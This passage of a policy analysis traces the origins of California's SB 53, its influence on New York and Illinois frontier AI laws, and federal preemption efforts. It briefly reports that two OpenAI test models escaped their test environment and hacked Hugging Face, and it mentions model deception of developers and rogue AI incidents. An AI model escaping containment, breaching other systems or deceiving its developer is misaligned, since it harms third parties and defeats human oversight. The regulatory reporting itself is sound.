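The final Code appeared two days after Wiener's July amendments, so it can't have been their source. Earlier drafts were public and could have influenced the amendments, but neither committee analysis names them as a source. SB 53's definition of an AI model resembles the EU's definition of an AI system, but both follow the OECD's wording.

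The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the law's central requirement came from industry. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. Wiener's press release said that the law "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that SB 53 would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did.

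In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 companies had also made safety promises to governments, including a pledge to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. SB 53 left that pledge out. It requires a company to explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model, but does not forbid the release.

SB 53 and the Code both draw on these company frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between the companies' published frameworks and the Code's safety measures. Since the frameworks came first, SB 53 and the Code could be similar without either having borrowed directly from the other.

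Trade associations opposed the bill or demanded amendments, but its revenue threshold came from a company's proposal. In July 2025 the committee added a threshold of $100 million, citing a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. The legislature later raised it to $500 million.

**Newsom's experts.** The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, shaped Wiener's second bill, SB 53. The group's report endorsed no particular bill, but it recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53's findings name the group, and the committee wrote that the bill was intended to implement the group's recommendations.

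On thresholds, the report cited the AI Act's default of 10^25 operations and the other criteria that European regulators can consider, such as a model's number of users. But its argument for transparency relied on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies had documented potentially irreversible harms internally. For evidence of current dangers, the report quoted Google's and OpenAI's own reports on their models.

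The legislature also departed from the experts' advice. They had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. Business groups quoted that warning when they argued against the revenue threshold, but the legislature kept the threshold. It also dropped the audits, although the experts had favoured outside evaluation.

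CSIS prefers the term "coevolution" to "Brussels effect", because many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation. CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, since it is urging the federal government to build on the state laws rather than dismiss them as EU imports, but the dates and texts support its view. The companies supplied the idea of a safety framework, the experts argued for requiring companies to publish it, and the contribution that can be traced to the EU was an example of how to keep a law's scope flexible.

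### OpenAI's request

In August 2025, OpenAI proposed the most direct route for European influence on California law. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the Code, which Lehane said contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

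OpenAI wanted California to let EU compliance replace a Californian duty. If the state had agreed, a European document would have determined what California required of many developers. This differs from the lobbying usually associated with the Brussels effect, in which companies ask for rules like the EU's.

Critics objected that a company could sign a code without obeying it. California would have had no way to check or enforce compliance, and a company could have offered Californians models that did not meet the Code's standards. The federal agreements were voluntary, and a company could leave them. SB 53 also required companies to publish some information that the Code did not require.

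The legislature adopted a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow that instead. The provision doesn't cover foreign rules or the duty to publish a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mistakenly gives the AI Act as an example of a federal standard that California would accept. European rules can matter only indirectly, through the requirement that a developer's framework describe how it incorporates international standards.

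### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, before Wiener expanded SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, inspired the act, which likewise prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

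California had already enacted SB 53 when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. CSIS reports that the final text of RAISE adopted California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, used its threshold of 50 deaths, and, like SB 53, included loss of control. New York dropped the ban on risky releases and the requirement for outside evaluation, but kept a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports.

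Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Like California's SB 53, it has a threshold of 50 deaths and two reporting deadlines, 15 days and 24 hours, while the Code has four deadlines. SB 315 also requires outside evaluation of models, which SB 53 does not. The Code requires this too, with exceptions, but Illinois had closer precedents in SB 1047, the first version of RAISE and the July 2025 text of SB 53.

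CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's version once the state had settled on one that industry could tolerate. This could be called a Sacramento effect, by analogy with the Brussels effect. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for European influence on the same bills, because the numbers they share are California's and differ from the EU's.

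### Calls to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. A break-in that injures nobody generally falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

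On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A year earlier the company had asked California to defer to EU or federal rules, and it had declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It now described its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become a national standard.

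Some observers questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the added costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he acknowledged that the safeguards might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California soon went further, through two new laws rather than the amendment OpenAI had requested. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while international standards were still developing.

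Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

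## Federal preemption and the charge of European influence

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can do this by statute, because valid federal law overrides state law. A statute can set a ceiling that no state may exceed, or a floor that states may add to. A company or the Justice Department can instead ask a court to strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The federal government can also attach conditions to grants, so that a state may lose money if it keeps its law. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so an order has to work through lawsuits or funding.

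The attempts at federal preemption so far differ in whether they would override state laws on building models, such as California's SB 53, or laws on using AI, such as Colorado's.

| Attempt | Method | Laws on building models | Laws on using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | statute | yes | yes | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | lawsuits, funding | yes | yes | Justice Department joined xAI's suit |
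| xAI's suit, April 2026 | lawsuit | no | yes | enforcement halted, no ruling on the law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | statute | yes, for three years | mostly no | discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | statute | yes, on catastrophic risk | no | introduced in the House |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | statute | probably | unclear | no published text |

### The moratorium and the executive order

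In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban would have covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. The ban would have made both Colorado's 2024 law and SB 53 unenforceable.

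Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, argued that state regulation would impede market growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The sponsors offered to shorten the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. President Trump supported them, calling for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He warned that China would otherwise catch up, and accused some states of trying to embed "DEI ideology" in AI models. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Congress again declined to pass it.

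Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order therefore objected to the law's purpose, which was American in origin, rather than to the clauses that came from Europe.

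The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The dates don't support this for Texas, where the sponsor narrowed the bill nine months before the order. The order may have added pressure in Colorado, but Governor Polis had wanted a simpler law since 2024. The order also didn't stop Illinois from passing its own frontier AI law.

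### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the 2024 law was due to take effect. Its main claim concerned the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*, the company argued that the law would compel its chatbot, Grok, to give answers that matched the state's views on diversity and fairness. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado and treated some systems more strictly than others because of what they produce.

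The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), it argued that the law would distort models' outputs and require developers to discriminate. That argument can be contested, since the law's text required reasonable care and not equal outcomes.

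None of these claims depends on where the law came from. For example, a court can decide whether a statute compels speech without considering whether the EU AI Act influenced its drafters.

Three days later a magistrate judge halted enforcement, at the request of both sides. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) works as follows:

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.
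- Weiser may not investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- Both terms extend to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and so to SB 26-189.

The order contains no finding that the law is unconstitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as one not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI.

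Weiser published proposed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in August. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while Weiser remains unable to enforce it. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, because the new law dropped the duty of care that the company had challenged. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

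### The bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would preserve laws on the use of AI and general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy.

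The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and would preempt two other California laws, AB 2013 and SB 942. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark synthetic content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and the state's own version would be displaced in either case.

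These two California laws resemble the EU AI Act more closely than SB 53 does, since the Act also requires summaries of training data and machine-readable marking of AI output. Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 burdens start-ups and open-source developers, and it preferred voluntary standards for watermarks. It did not cite European influence as a reason for overriding either law.

The line between developing and using AI is less clear than the draft suggests. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. A state law on hiring software might require tests before release, and a court would then have to decide whether the law regulated development or use. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so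 there is no firm precedent for interpreting it. Colorado's new law mostly governs use and would probably survive, although its documentation duties for developers could raise the same question.

The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July, contains a narrower override. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on new state duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to BillTrack50, the preempted subjects include transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while those left to the states include consumer protection and the protection of minors. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

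By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 53 contains neither the duty of care nor the power to block releases. Cruz was leading the talks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the bill would override Colorado's law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

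### The argument from European influence

Some supporters of preemption argue that state AI laws are a foreign import. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The state laws copy the EU's.
2. EU-style rules slow innovation.
3. Congress should therefore override the state laws.

Dean Ball made the best-documented case that copying occurred. Cruz had raised the wider charge of European influence in November 2024, when he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate foreign organisations under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department.

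Cruz's main target was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that had published Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, his evidence was that the Centre had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and co-hosted a conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He warned that adopting European policies would "set the U.S. behind China".

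Cruz's letter offers little evidence that the Centre brought EU law to America, which is a separate question from whether it should have registered. Britain is outside the EU and has taken a less restrictive approach to AI, and the activities Cruz listed concerned federal policy rather than state bills. His mention of the EU's office in San Francisco was more relevant, since the EU's envoy to Silicon Valley had testified in Sacramento that February. In 2026 the Office of Congressman Lance Gooden announced a similar request to the Justice Department, this time about alleged Chinese influence.

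Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025 that policies like the EU's would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Gross, in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, quotes his warning that American companies could be squeezed between the "Brussels Effect of overzealous European regulation" and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local mandates. In that passage, Thierer presented Brussels and Sacramento as separate pressures on companies, so his worry about state mandates would apply even if California had borrowed nothing from the EU.

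Colorado's first draft copied from the EU AI Act, but little of that text became law. California's SB 53 drew mainly on AI companies' own safety frameworks. The 2026 House bills therefore target the laws with the weakest evidence of copying, and largely spare laws like Colorado's first draft, where the evidence was strongest.

**Do EU-style rules slow innovation?** Europe has far fewer leading AI models than the United States, but the AI Act can't explain much of that gap. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered the Act one factor among several and noted that it had been in effect for only about nine months. He gave more weight to Europe's long preference for privacy and transparency, which he thought had "serious costs" for innovation. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley mainly blamed Europe's weaker technology labour market and scarcer finance. At the same hearing,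 Trahan cited American bankruptcy law, immigration policy and tolerance of risk.

Salib's point about privacy law helps Thierer's side most, because the GDPR has applied since 2018 and has had time to affect companies. But it is indirect evidence about a law like SB 53, which regulates neither personal data nor most AI companies. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of what they cost.

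Even if the first two claims were true, Congress would still need a reason to think its own rules would be less harmful than the states' to justify preemption. A rule that slows innovation does so regardless of who wrote it first. The federal drafts offer little support for this part of the argument, because they keep many of the duties that supposedly came from the EU.

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Great American AI Act draft |
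|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25, set by the AI Act | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | required and public | required, mainly for the AI Office | required and public |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | same deadlines as SB 53 |
| Outside checks | company discloses whether it used any | required, with exceptions | licensed auditor within a year, then every six months |

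Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the draft would count some safety incidents that harmed nobody and would leave out a model's deception of its developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The audit duty goes well beyond SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls it more onerous than the EU's approach, under which a manufacturer may declare its own product compliant. That comparison fits high-risk systems better than frontier models, because the Code already calls for outside evaluation of frontier models. Bullock also identified a weakness in the draft, which would require a developer to hire an auditor and open its records but might not require it to act on the auditor's findings.

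### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption more often argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. A company that sells hiring software nationwide may face several definitions of an automated decision and several sets of notices. The cost of complying is the same whether the rules originated in the states or in the EU.

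The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used only this argument when they announced the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), they promised a single national standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork" and did not mention Europe.

The charge that states are copying the EU AI Act is in tension with the complaint that their laws form a patchwork. If every state had closely copied the Act, their laws would be nearly uniform and companies would have fewer differences to deal with. The EU passed the Act partly to avoid a patchwork of national laws, as Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the May 2025 hearing.

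The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company can comply with all three by following the strictest. The patchwork argument for federal preemption is stronger for laws on the use of AI, which differ more between states, but the House bills would leave most of those laws in place.

State officials reply that they legislated because Congress had not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. The resistance extends beyond Democratic states. Florida went to court in 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A federal floor would meet Carson's objection, but companies would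 still have to follow any stricter state law.
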